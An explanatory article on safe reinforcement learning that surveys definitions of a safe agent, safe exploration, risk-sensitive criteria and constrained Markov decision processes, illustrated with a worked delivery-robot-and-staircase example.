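# Safe reinforcement learning: what counts as a safe agent, safe exploration, and the role of known costs

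## Learning by trial and error, and how it does harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. The program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that have scored well, without being shown the correct one. Researchers have applied the method to many problems, including board games, robots, energy management and chemical plants. A bad action may lose only a few points in a game, but on a physical machine it can wreck the machine or injure someone. A program that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings has to try some bad actions to find out which ones are bad.

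Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train such programs without unacceptable harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives the definition most often used as a starting point. It defines the field as the process of learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable system performance, respect safety constraints, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

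### The basic vocabulary

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state*. The agent chooses an *action*, the environment moves to the next state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can be a lookup table or a neural network, and it may involve chance.

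An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally. Because the dynamics involve chance, the same policy can produce a different return in each episode. The usual aim is therefore to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all the ways an episode could go.

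States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of the problem. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action.

Work on safety commonly adds a *cost function*, which is separate from the reward and assigns a number to unsafe states or actions. One simple version, which García and Fernández describe from earlier work, equals 1 when the agent enters an error state and 0 otherwise. With a cost function in hand, a designer can set a limit on the cost instead of relying on the reward to discourage accidents. A cost is only "one way of encoding safety", as Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put it, though it is the way that most of the current literature has adopted. (Some older papers use the word "cost"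 for the reward with its sign reversed. That is a different thing, since it adds no information the reward did not already carry.)

### A delivery robot beside a staircase

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a building. It earns 20 for arriving and loses 1 for every step, with no discounting. Two routes lead to the destination. The short route takes 4 steps along the edge of a staircase, with a 1% chance of falling at each step, and a fall ends the episode. The long route takes 10 steps and is safe.

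On the short route, the robot survives each step with probability 0.99 and all four steps with probability 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.9606, so it falls on about 3.94% of trips.

On the short route, the robot collects the 20 only if it arrives, which contributes 20 × 0.9606 = 19.21 to the expected return. Each step subtracts 1, including one that ends in a fall. The robot always takes the first step and takes each later one only if it has not yet fallen, so the expected number of steps is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + 0.9703 = 3.94. (The fall probability has the same digits because 1% of the steps end in a fall.) The expected return is therefore 19.21 − 3.94 = 15.27, compared with 20 − 10 = 10 for the long route.

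If the cost function is 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else, the expected cost of a trip equals the probability that the robot falls, since it can fall at most once per trip.

| Route | Steps | Chance of a fall per trip | Expected return | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | up to 4 | 3.94% | 15.27 | 0.0394 |
| Long | 10 | 0% | 10 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected return takes the short route because its average return is comfortably higher. The reward has no term for a smashed robot or for a person standing at the bottom of the stairs, so a fall only forfeits the 20 for the parcel. A successful short trip returns 16, and about 96% of trips succeed, so the failures lower the average by less than one point. The agent has learned correctly, and more training would not change its choice. A robot with perfect knowledge of the staircase would still use it on every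 trip, and would fall about 39 times in a thousand trips.

### Exploration

At first the robot has no such knowledge. To find out which route gives more reward, it must sometimes take an action that does not look best on present evidence, which is called *exploration*. Its opposite, *exploitation*, means taking the action with the highest estimated reward so far. An agent that only exploits may settle on a poor option and never learn that a better one existed.

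The simplest method of exploration is *epsilon-greedy*. The designer picks a small probability ε, say 0.1. At each decision, the agent picks an action at random with probability 0.1, with all actions equally likely, and otherwise takes its best-rated action. Suppose the robot makes a single choice between the two routes where they divide. Half of its random picks are the short route, so even while its estimates favour the long route, it takes the stairs on 5% of trips and falls about 2 times per thousand trips. Once its estimates favour the short route, it takes the stairs on 95% of trips and falls about 37 times per thousand.

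The 2 falls happen when the robot experiments with an option it currently rates as inferior. Most of the 37 happen because its objective leaves out falls, so they would continue even if the robot stopped exploring.

Epsilon-greedy cannot distinguish a harmless experiment from a dangerous one. García and Fernández describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions", and note that random exploration has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. On the staircase, where the risk of falling is 1% per step, the chance of completing 17 short trips, or 68 steps, without a fall is 0.99⁶⁸, or about one half. A robot could easily make a dozen trips, receive a return of 16 each time, and have no evidence of danger until it falls. Even then, one fall is weak evidence about whether the true risk per step is 1% or 5%.

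More sophisticated exploration does not necessarily reduce harm. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that some algorithms treat untried actions as if they were likely to be good, which leads the agent to the places it understands least. They add that methods which follow one exploratory plan for a long time could do more damage than random actions, because a coherent bad plan may be more insidious.

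Engineers commonly try to prevent harm from trial and error by hard-coding what the agent does in dangerous situations. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter whose programmers override the learned policy with a fixed climbing manoeuvre whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers can list them in advance, but less well for an agent that runs a power grid, which could fail in a great many ways.

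### Dynamics, reward and cost as separate unknowns

"The agent does not know its environment" can mean several things, and safe-exploration methods differ sharply in which of them they intend. An agent may lack:

- the dynamics: the robot cannot tell how likely a step beside the stairs is to end in a fall;
- the reward: it cannot tell what a delivery is worth, or where the parcel should go;
- the cost: it cannot tell that lying at the foot of the stairs is a bad outcome.

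An agent can lack any one of these and still have the others. Many safe-exploration methods assume that the agent has the reward and the cost from the start and that only the dynamics, meaning how a state and an action lead to the next state, are unknown. A recent example is *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), illustrated with a car that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The method draws a finite set of plausible versions of the dynamics and looks for a policy that keeps the expected cost within the limit under every one of them. This requirement applies in each training episode as well as at the end. Vignola and colleagues argue that, because the dynamics are uncertain, every interaction with the environment is in some sense exploratory, even when the agent is not trying to learn anything.

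The assumption fits much of engineering practice. A designer can usually say that a collision is bad, and write a function that detects one, long before anyone knows which steering commands on which road surface will cause one. Under this assumption, the delivery robot can recognise the foot of the stairs as forbidden without having been there, and has to learn only which steps risk taking it there.

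An agent can also know the effects of its actions but not which states are safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a Mars rover that has to collect geological samples in unfamiliar terrain. In their model, the rover knows exactly where each move will take it, but it doesn't know the scientific value of each location or whether the ground there is safe, and it receives only noisy measurements of both as it travels. To begin, it needs a set of starting locations already known to be safe and a bound on how quickly safety can change from one place to the next.

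In both problems, the agent starts safely and widens its activity as its uncertainty shrinks. Vignola and colleagues need somebody to supply the cost function, while Murali and colleagues need an instrument that measures safety at each place the rover visits and a threshold that separates safe readings from unsafe ones. Neither agent works out for itself what should count as harm.

### How the field began

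Early work dealt more with risk in the finished policy than with accidents during learning. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value "can be treacherous" for making decisions and observed that most researchers in the field had not yet taken up the subject. García and Fernández reproduce his example of two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and the second 310 + 2γ, so the first is better by one point under the standard criterion. In the worst case, however, the first returns only 44 + 2γ, while the second still returns 310 + 2γ. Heger proposed choosing the policy with the best worst case, and gave a version of Q-learning (a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state) to find it. Under this rule the delivery robot takes the long route, which always returns 10, because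 the worst outcome on the short route is a fall on the fourth step, with a return of −4.

A criterion of this kind can change which policy the agent ends up with, but it does not prevent harm while the agent is learning. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) objected that earlier work on risk, including Heger's, either assumed that the dynamics were known or tolerated undesirable states during exploration. Several of them worked at Siemens, and they wanted an agent to explore the controls of a real plant without damaging it. They counted a transition as fatal if its reward fell below a fixed threshold, rather than using a separate cost function. The agent also had a backup policy for returning the system to familiar, safe states.

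Hans and colleagues ran their test in a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, in which burning more fuel gives more power but can set off a "humming" that damages the machine. The reward can be high even when damage is already unavoidable. By their equations, at a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming level of 1 the reward is about 3.2, far above the fatal threshold of −1. But the humming grows at every step while fuel stays above 0.5, and the controller can lower fuel by only 0.05 per step. Even if it cuts fuel as fast as it can from then on, the humming reaches about 8.9 on the sixth step and the reward drops below −1. No other sequence of actions avoids the damage either. In both of their experiments, they explored large parts of the possible states safely, but the simulation had only two state variables, and they left the real plant for future work.

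In 2015, García and Fernández surveyed the research and sorted it into methods that change what the agent maximises, as Heger's does, and methods that change how it explores, as those of Hans and colleagues do. The "and/or" in their definition of safe reinforcement learning lets it cover both. The definition admits an agent that falls down the stairs hundreds of times in training and never afterwards, as well as one that must not fall even once. These requirements are very different, so calling a method "safe" means little until it is clear whether the agent must be safe during training or only afterwards.

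A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought the topic to a wider audience. Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, and thought it was arguably the most studied of the five. Their running example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

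They also sorted the problems by cause, and placed safe exploration among those where the designer has specified the correct objective but the agent acts on poor information. The delivery robot could take the stairs because of poor information or because of a wrong objective. It has an exploration problem if it takes them because it has not yet learned about the 1% risk. But if it has learned the risk exactly and still takes the stairs, for an expected 15.27 against 10, the objective is at fault, and better exploration will not change its choice.

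## Competing definitions of a safe agent

If the delivery robot knows the exact risk of the stairs and still takes them, it needs a different objective, and the designer has to decide what a safe robot would do instead. Researchers disagree about the answer. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the field's name "heavily overloaded" and find four meanings in use: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and acceptance of human intervention. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, write that safety in robust control usually means keeping performance within a bound, while roboticists usually mean keeping the machine out of physically bad states.

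The delivery robot is a convenient test because its outcomes are easy to work out by hand. On the short route, its return is 16 with probability 0.9606. Otherwise it falls, and its return is −1, −2, −3 or −4 depending on the step at which it falls, each with a probability of about 1%. On the long route, its return is always 10.

### The best worst case

Under Heger's criterion, the agent chooses the policy whose worst possible episode is least bad:

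max over π of [ min over w of R(w) ]

Here π is a policy and w is any episode that can happen under π. In Heger's example, an agent that follows this rule gives up one point of expected return. Under the same rule, the delivery robot takes the long route, since 10 is better than −4.

The formula's flaw is that it leaves out probabilities. Suppose the robot's motor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on the last step of the long route, before the parcel arrives. That episode returns −10, which is worse than −4, so the robot now takes the stairs. It falls on 3.94% of trips to avoid a one-in-a-million breakdown. García and Fernández report the objection that the criterion is too restrictive because it gives full weight to severe events that may never occur. They also describe a softer version, again from Heger, in which the agent ignores the worst returns if their combined probability is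 below a chosen level. With the level at 1%, the robot ignores the motor failure but still counts falls, so it returns to the long route.

Learning by this criterion is harder than stating it. Heger's version of Q-learning updates its estimate for an action a in a state s by the rule

Q̂(s, a) ← min[ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) ]

where r is the reward just received, s′ the next state and a′ an action available there. Because of the outer minimum, the estimate can go down but never up. After one fall, the robot's estimate for that step stays low however many safe crossings follow. Gaskett tried the algorithm in a simulated cliff world with an element of chance, and García and Fernández report that he found its pessimism so extreme that it could do more harm than good. The agent did not reach its goal. Gaskett's own compromise values the next state at a mixture of its best and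 worst actions. With an equal mixture the agent was just as pessimistic, though it did sometimes arrive.

A designer can also apply the worst case to the agent's ignorance and leave luck to the average. The agent then considers a set P of possible dynamics and maximises the expected return under the least favourable member p:

max over π of [ min over p in P of E(R) under π and p ]

The robot's choice depends on how large the set is. If it knows only that the risk per step lies between 0 and 5%, the lowest expected return on the short route is 12.58. That is more than the long route's 10, so the robot takes the stairs, where it might fall on as many as 18.5% of trips. If the range extends to 10%, the lowest expected return drops to 9.68 and the robot takes the long route. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) defines an idealised agent of this type, with a single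 adjustable number that sets how many models of the world it considers. The agent is designed this way because nobody can list all the bad outcomes in a complex environment in advance.

### Penalties for risk

Risk-sensitive criteria keep the average but correct it for the spread of outcomes. The best known subtracts the variance of the return, multiplied by a weight β:

E(R) − β Var(R)

The variance is about 12.99 on the short route and zero on the long one. The robot therefore takes the long route if β is above 0.41, and the short route otherwise.

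Variance counts good surprises as heavily as bad ones. With β at 0.5, the robot takes the long route, which scores 10. If one customer in ten on that route gives a tip worth 20, the expected return rises to 12, but the variance rises to 36, so the score drops to 12 − 0.5 × 36 = −6. The robot then switches to the short route by the stairs, which scores 8.78. García and Fernández list this symmetry among the limitations of variance, along with its tendency to understate very unlikely, very severe outcomes.

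*Exponential utility* avoids the trouble with tips. The agent maximises

(1/β) log E(exp(βR))

which for small β is close to E(R) + (β/2) Var(R). A negative β makes the agent averse to risk. (García and Fernández give the opposite sign in their general definition of β, but their expansion of this formula agrees with the reading here.) At β = −0.2 the short route scores 11.24 and the robot takes it. At β = −0.25 it scores 9.46, and the robot takes the long route. A tip now raises the score of the long route, from 10 to 10.42, because a higher return always increases the utility.

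With a strongly negative β, however, the robot repeats its old mistake. At β = −2, the one-in-a-million motor failure lowers the long route's score to −3.09, against −1.76 for the short route, so the robot takes the stairs. This fits a result that García and Fernández cite, that maximising expected exponential utility is equivalent to solving a worst-case problem over a set of possible dynamics. They add that the best policy may change with time, which makes the criterion awkward to use with standard methods such as Q-learning.

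*Conditional value at risk* is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For returns, the formula is

CVaR(R) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α

where q(u) is the return that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. At α = 1 this is the ordinary expected return, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst case. The worst 5% of short trips consists of the 3.94% that end in a fall and 1.06% that succeed, with an average return of 1.43. The robot takes the long route for any α below about 12%. But a hazard much rarer than α barely affects the score. If the risk were 0.1% per step, the worst 5% of short trips would average 14.52, and the robot would take the stairs and fall about 4 times per thousand trips.

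All of these criteria, including the worst case, depend on the return, so a small change to the reward can undermine them all. Suppose the company pays the 20 when the robot collects the parcel instead of when it arrives. A fall on the first step then returns 19, and a successful short trip returns 16. No outcome on the stairs is worse than 16, so the worst-case criterion, exponential utility and conditional value at risk all favour the stairs at every setting. The variance penalty also favours them unless β is above about 45.

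Ray, Achiam and Amodei make this objection in general form in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They consider any definition of safety based only on the return from a single fixed reward inadequate, because it confuses task performance with safety. They also point out that a designer cannot find and check the trade-off weight that meets a safety requirement before running the algorithm. The threshold of 0.41 was easy to find only because the risk on the stairs was known.

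García and Fernández describe one alternative, from Geibel and Wysotzki, that replaces the variance with the probability of ending in an error state. A fall then counts against a route regardless of when the reward arrives. With the original reward, the robot takes the long route once the weight on a fall exceeds about 134 points. But someone has to tell the agent that the foot of the stairs is an error state.

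### Forbidden states

The simplest definition is that a safe agent never enters a state that people have labelled unsafe. Ray and colleagues attribute this definition to Hans and colleagues, although the original paper calls a transition fatal when its reward falls below a threshold. The difference matters for the delivery robot, which earns −1 for every step, including one that ends in a fall, so no reward threshold can separate falls from other steps. A person has to label the foot of the stairs as unsafe or give it a lower reward.

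Avoiding the forbidden states themselves is not enough, because an agent may already be doomed before it reaches one, as in the gas turbine. Hans and colleagues therefore grade the states leading up to the danger:

- An action is *fatal* if it can cause a fatal transition with any positive probability.
- A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens.
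- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but offers at least one action that is fatal or can lead to a supercritical state.
- A state is *safe* if it is neither critical nor supercritical.

A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states, and gets from any critical state to a safe one in a finite number of non-fatal steps. If falls are labelled fatal, a position beside the stairs is supercritical when every move from it risks a fall. The point where the routes divide is critical, and a safe policy takes the long route from there.

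The words "any positive probability" make the definition very strict, because a one-in-a-million risk counts the same as a certainty. If the designer also labels a motor failure as fatal, both routes are unsafe, and the robot can comply only by never setting out.

It has another weakness, which Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) demonstrate with a counter-example in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Two policies take the same first action and arrive in the same state. One then has at least a 0.8 chance of getting home, while the other is certain to end up in a state it can never leave. Neither the action nor the state can be labelled safe or unsafe, since both policies use them. The same problem arises on the stairs if the company will accept at most a 5% chance of a fall over the robot's working life. One short trip is acceptable because it carries a 3.94% chance of a fall, but a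 second trip over the same stretch of floor raises the total to 7.73%, which exceeds the limit. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that "safe" should describe policies.

### Being able to get back

Their own definition starts from *ergodicity*, the property that an agent can reach any state from any other by some policy. In an ergodic environment, the agent can eventually undo every mistake. Most theory of exploration assumes this, but a crashed helicopter cannot take off again. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require the agent to preserve its ability to return. They call an outbound policy δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

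P(the agent gets back to its home state after a recall at time T) ≥ δ

The probability accounts for chance events on the way out and back, and for the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics. δ is set below 1 because in most environments some very unlikely sequence of events can break the system.

Suppose the operator recalls the delivery robot when it arrives, and the robot can drive home by the long route. A robot that takes the short route out, by the stairs, gets home with probability 0.9606, so that route is safe at δ = 0.95 and unsafe at δ = 0.99. The long route is safe at any δ.

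The return policy must be one that the agent could choose with the knowledge it has. Suppose a robot can take either of two lifts home, but one is broken and the robot will be stuck for good if it enters that one. A way home exists whichever lift is broken, but the robot does not know which to take. Moldovan and Abbeel show that this would count as safe under a definition requiring only that some way home exists. They also reject averaging the possible dynamics before judging safety. If a door always opens in one possible version of the world and never opens in the other, it opens half the time in the averaged model, so a robot that keeps pushing is sure to get through in that model even though it might never do so in the real world.

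Returnability is attractive because nobody has to list the hazards. Bıyık and colleagues adopt a similar definition because deriving a suitable measure of safety is not trivial in many robotics tasks. They consider a state safe if the agent can use what it already knows to get from there to a set of states known to be safe. For a quadrotor drone, that set might consist of various hovering positions.

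Critics reply that returnability forbids too much. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016) argue that some problems have no inverse actions, and that in others a return to the start is impossible or not even desirable. Ray and colleagues, who credit the point to earlier work by Pecka and Svoboda, say that the definition rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones, though they accept it as a rule of thumb for some robots. If the delivery robot's state records who has the parcel, handing it over is irreversible, because the robot can never return to its home state of standing at the depot with the parcel on board. At any δ above zero, a policy that has handed over the parcel by the time of the recall therefore counts as unsafe.

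Returnability can also permit harmful behavior. A robot that runs over someone's foot and then drives home satisfies the definition, unless the state description includes the injury.

Several variants answer part of the criticism. Bıyık and colleagues require the agent to be able to return to a set of states, which could include one in which the robot is empty at the depot. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine returnability with a separate safety constraint, which can rule out harms that the agent could drive away from. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework can also include other constraints. Each of these changes requires a person to specify which states are acceptable, and so loses some of the original appeal.

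### Never getting worse

Ray and colleagues describe another branch of research that treats any fall in return during training as unsafe. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, each update from the current policy πₖ to the next must satisfy

J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ)

*Monotonic improvement* suits factory operators who already have a good controller and want a better one without a period of worse performance in between, provided that the reward covers everything they care about.

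Under the delivery robot's reward, every update can satisfy this definition while making falls more frequent. Suppose the robot starts on the long route and, with each update, uses the stairs on a larger share of trips. Each update raises both its expected return and its rate of falls. When it uses the stairs on 10% of trips, its expected return is 10.53 and it falls about 4 times per thousand trips. At 100%, its expected return is 15.27 and it falls about 39 times per thousand trips. The definition classes a switch from the stairs back to the long route as unsafe, because it lowers expected return by 5.27 points.

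### Preferences and side effects

Ray and colleagues describe a large body of work that counts an agent as safe if it acts according to human preferences. In the simplest form, people compare possible behaviours, and the agent must not choose one if they rank another available behaviour higher. Nobody has to write a reward or a list of forbidden states, and a person who knows about the falls will probably send the robot by the long route.

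The verdict depends on what people have seen. An evaluator who watches recordings of ten short trips has about a 67% chance of seeing no falls. After seeing ten quick deliveries without a fall, the evaluator may well prefer the stairs. The agent can then follow that preference perfectly and still fall 39 times per thousand trips.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include a correct objective and a means of human intervention in their working definition of safe reinforcement learning. They trace the two ideas to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. A designer can fit an emergency stop to a robot on either delivery route, so having one does not distinguish the routes. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez regard such a mechanism as mandatory for real applications but insufficient to make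 an agent safe.

*Side effects* are harms that an agent causes in the course of a task because nobody told it what to leave alone. On this view, a safe agent does its job while changing as little else as possible. One way to make that exact is to maximise

E(R) − λ E(D)

where D measures how far the world ends up from a baseline, such as what would have happened had the agent done nothing, and λ is a weight. Other researchers, Ray and colleagues note, take their evidence from the initial state of the environment, on the assumption that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a row of plant pots is still standing in the corridor, the residents presumably want it to stay that way.

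A penalty on change can fail because the task is itself a change. Suppose that a delivered parcel counts as 1 unit of D and a fall as 10, and that the robot can also stay at the depot for a return of zero. The robot takes the stairs when λ is below about 11.3 and stays at the depot when λ is higher. It never takes the long route, because any λ large enough to make the long route better than the stairs also makes staying at the depot better than both. The designer can fix this by counting a fall as 15 units or by exempting the delivery, but either fix requires deciding which changes matter.

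### Where the definitions conflict

Some of these definitions conflict. If the robot already uses the stairs, the worst-case criterion and a label on the foot of the stairs both require it to switch to the long route, but monotonic improvement forbids the switch. If the long route has a possible tip and β is 0.5, an agent that penalises variance takes the stairs and a worst-case agent does not. If the state records who has the parcel, returnability forbids the delivery that the customer wants. Knowing more about the stairs would not resolve any of these conflicts, because nearly all the examples already assume that the robot knows every probability exactly.

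The table applies each definition to the original problem, with no tips or motor failures. For returnability, the state records only the robot's location.

| Definition | What the designer must supply | Single episodes or averages | Verdict on the two routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best worst case | Reward; every possible outcome | Single episodes | Long |
| Variance penalty | Reward; weight β | Averages | Long if β is above 0.41 |
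| Exponential utility | Reward; β | Averages | Short at β = −0.2, long at β = −0.25 |
| Conditional value at risk | Reward; fraction α | Average over the worst episodes | Long if α is below about 12% |
| No forbidden states | Labels or a threshold | Single episodes | Long |
| Returnability | Home state; recall time; δ | Probability across episodes | Both safe at δ = 0.95, only the long route at δ = 0.99 |
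| Monotonic improvement | Reward; a starting policy | Averages | Allows a switch from long to short, forbids the reverse |
| Human preferences | People's comparisons | Either, depending on what people compare | Long if people know about the falls, possibly short if they do not |
| Few side effects | Reward; baseline; measure of change; weight λ | Averages | Depends on λ and on what counts as change |

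## Safety as a limit on a cost function

To stop the delivery robot from trading falls for points, a designer can leave the reward unchanged, count falls with a separate cost function and limit the count. The usual model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions and a limit on each. The reference work, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), covers controllers that have several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and optimise one of them subject to limits on the others.

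The standard problem is to find the policy that solves

maximise E(R) subject to E(C) ≤ d

Here C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … is the total cost of an episode, added up in the same way as the return, and d is the cost limit, which the designer chooses. A policy that keeps within the limit is *feasible*.

Suppose the company will accept ten falls per thousand trips. With a cost of 1 for a fall, as before, the limit is d = 0.01. Always taking the stairs has an expected cost of 0.0394 per trip, which exceeds the limit. Always taking the long route is feasible and has an expected cost of 0. The robot can get a higher return within the limit by choosing randomly between the routes at the point where they divide. If it takes the stairs with probability p, its expected return is 10 + 5.27p and its expected cost is 0.0394p. The return grows with p, so the best policy uses the largest p that the limit permits,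 which is 0.01/0.0394 = 0.254. Its expected return is 11.34.

Without a constraint, the robot would never need to choose at random, because an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with M constraints needs at most M actions beyond the one per state. The delivery robot has one constraint and needs one extra action, where the routes divide.

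Randomness of this kind can be hard to defend. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, raises the problem of accountability, since someone whom the robot hits at the foot of the stairs may not accept a random draw as the explanation. But if random choices were banned, the delivery robot would go back to earning 10. In general, it is NP-hard even to check whether any deterministic policy is feasible, so no known algorithm does this efficiently on every large problem. The problem is much easier if the agent may randomise and the dynamics are known, because return and cost are then both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a designer can find the best policy by linear programming.

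A limit on the average also makes what the robot may do in one situation depend on unrelated situations. Suppose half of the robot's trips now start from a second depot, which has no access to the stairs. Those trips use none of the allowance, so on the other half the robot can take the stairs with probability 0.508 instead of 0.254, although the stairs are as dangerous as before. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on averages can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on that principle. Limits on individual runs do not cause this problem.

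### Averages, probabilities and single runs

Two policies can have the same expected cost and do different kinds of harm. Suppose a warehouse robot makes trips of 100 steps and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within half a metre of a person. Under policy A, it passes that close to somebody at step 50 of every trip, for a cost of 1 per trip. Under policy B, it keeps its distance on 99 trips out of 100 but stays that close to somebody for all 100 steps of the remaining trip, for a cost of 100 on that trip and an average of 1 per trip.

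Both policies cost 1 unit per trip on average, so both satisfy a limit of 1 on expected cost. Only policy A satisfies a limit of 1 on the cost of every trip, and only policy B satisfies a limit of 1% on the chance of any cost at all.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven ways to write the constraint. Three of them limit an average:

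- the expected total cost of an episode, as in the standard problem;
- the expected number of steps in unsafe states, which is the same thing with a cost of 1 for each unsafe state;
- the expected cost at each step, with a limit that can differ from step to step.

The step-by-step version can separate A from B. At step 50, the expected cost is 1 under A and 0.01 under B. If the limit is 0.01 at every step, B passes and A fails, even though their total expected costs are equal.

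Another formulation, the *joint chance constraint*, limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state, regardless of how long the agent stays there. Wachi and colleagues describe it as very hard to solve directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This substitute is conservative, because every episode with an unsafe state has at least one unsafe step, so the expected number is never smaller than the probability. It can be much stricter than necessary. To guarantee a probability of at most 1%, the designer would have to limit the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01. Policy B meets the 1% requirement but averages 1 unsafe step per trip, a hundred times that limit. For the delivery robot, the probability and the expected number are equal, because a fall ends the trip.

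The remaining three formulations must hold on every run, except for events of probability zero. The designer can limit the total cost of each episode, set a fixed limit on the cost of each step, or let the step limit change over time, as a speed limit changes along a road. The table gives one possible limit for each formulation and shows whether each of the two warehouse policies meets it.

| What the designer limits | Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
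| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected total cost | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Expected number of unsafe steps | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Expected cost at each step | 0.01 at every step | Fails | Passes |
| Probability of any unsafe step | 1% | Fails | Passes |
| Total cost of every episode | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Cost of every step, fixed limit | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Cost of every step, changing limit | 1 at step 50, otherwise 0 | Passes | Fails |

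One intermediate option, which Ray and colleagues mention, is to limit the conditional value at risk of the cost. This is the average cost over the worst trips, and for the worst 10% it is 1 under A and 10 under B.

The right choice depends on how the harm accumulates. A limit on total cost works well for wear on a machine, where a hundred small scrapes may be as bad as one large one. If a single event can kill somebody, its probability matters more than the average number of steps spent in danger. Wachi and colleagues note that requirements on every run usually increase safety and reduce reward. In the staircase example, a fall costs 1, so limiting the cost of every trip to less than 1 rules out any chance of a fall and leaves only the long route.

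Some of these problems are also computationally hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives an efficient approximation algorithm that covers limits on expected cost, on the probability of exceeding a budget, and on the cost of every run. It finds a policy with at least the optimal return, but the policy may exceed the limit by a small amount that the designer chooses. McMahan also proves that no efficient algorithm can give a better guarantee unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

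### Keeping track of the remaining budget

A limit on a total is awkward for an agent that makes one decision at a time, since it cannot judge a single action against the limit without knowing what else the episode will cost. Wachi and colleagues, who build on earlier work, convert the total into a limit on each step. The agent keeps a running budget z, which starts at the cost limit:

z₀ = d and zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ

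With γ = 1, this is just subtraction. If the limit is 5 and the first three steps cost 2, 0 and 3, the budget drops to 3, stays at 3 and then drops to 0. With a smaller γ, later costs count for less, so the remaining budget can cover more of them, and dividing by γ accounts for this. Costs are never negative, so once the budget falls below zero, it stays there. An episode therefore stays within its limit exactly when the cost of each step is no more than the budget remaining at that step.

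The resulting step limits cannot be fixed numbers. In an episode of two steps with a total limit of 1, one permitted policy incurs a cost of 1 on the first step and none on the second, and another does the reverse. Any fixed pair of step limits that admits both policies must allow a cost of at least 1 on each step, so it also admits a policy with a total cost of 2. The limit on the second step therefore has to depend on the cost incurred on the first.

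The same difficulty affects limits on the expected total. For these, Wachi and colleagues set each step's limit to the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy. They conclude that step-by-step formulations are general enough to cover limits on totals, but this is true only if the step limits are allowed to vary with the agent's history or policy, so a designer cannot write them down in advance.

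Suppose the warehouse robot has a cost limit of 1 per trip and approaches a narrow aisle where somebody is standing. It may pass if it has kept its distance so far, but it must wait if it has already brushed past someone. Its position is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on position cannot be right in both, and the state must also include how much of the limit remains.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, build a method on this idea. ("Sauté" stands for "safety augmented".) In the terms used here, it has three steps:

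1. Add the remaining budget z to the state, so that the agent can take it into account.
2. Leave the reward unchanged as long as z is zero or more.
3. Once z is below zero, replace the reward at every step with a large penalty n.

The result is an ordinary Markov decision process on a larger set of states, which standard algorithms can solve. If the penalty is infinite, any policy with a finite expected loss stays within the budget with probability 1. Computers cannot use an infinite penalty, but Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal values for a finite penalty n converge to those for the infinite penalty as n grows.

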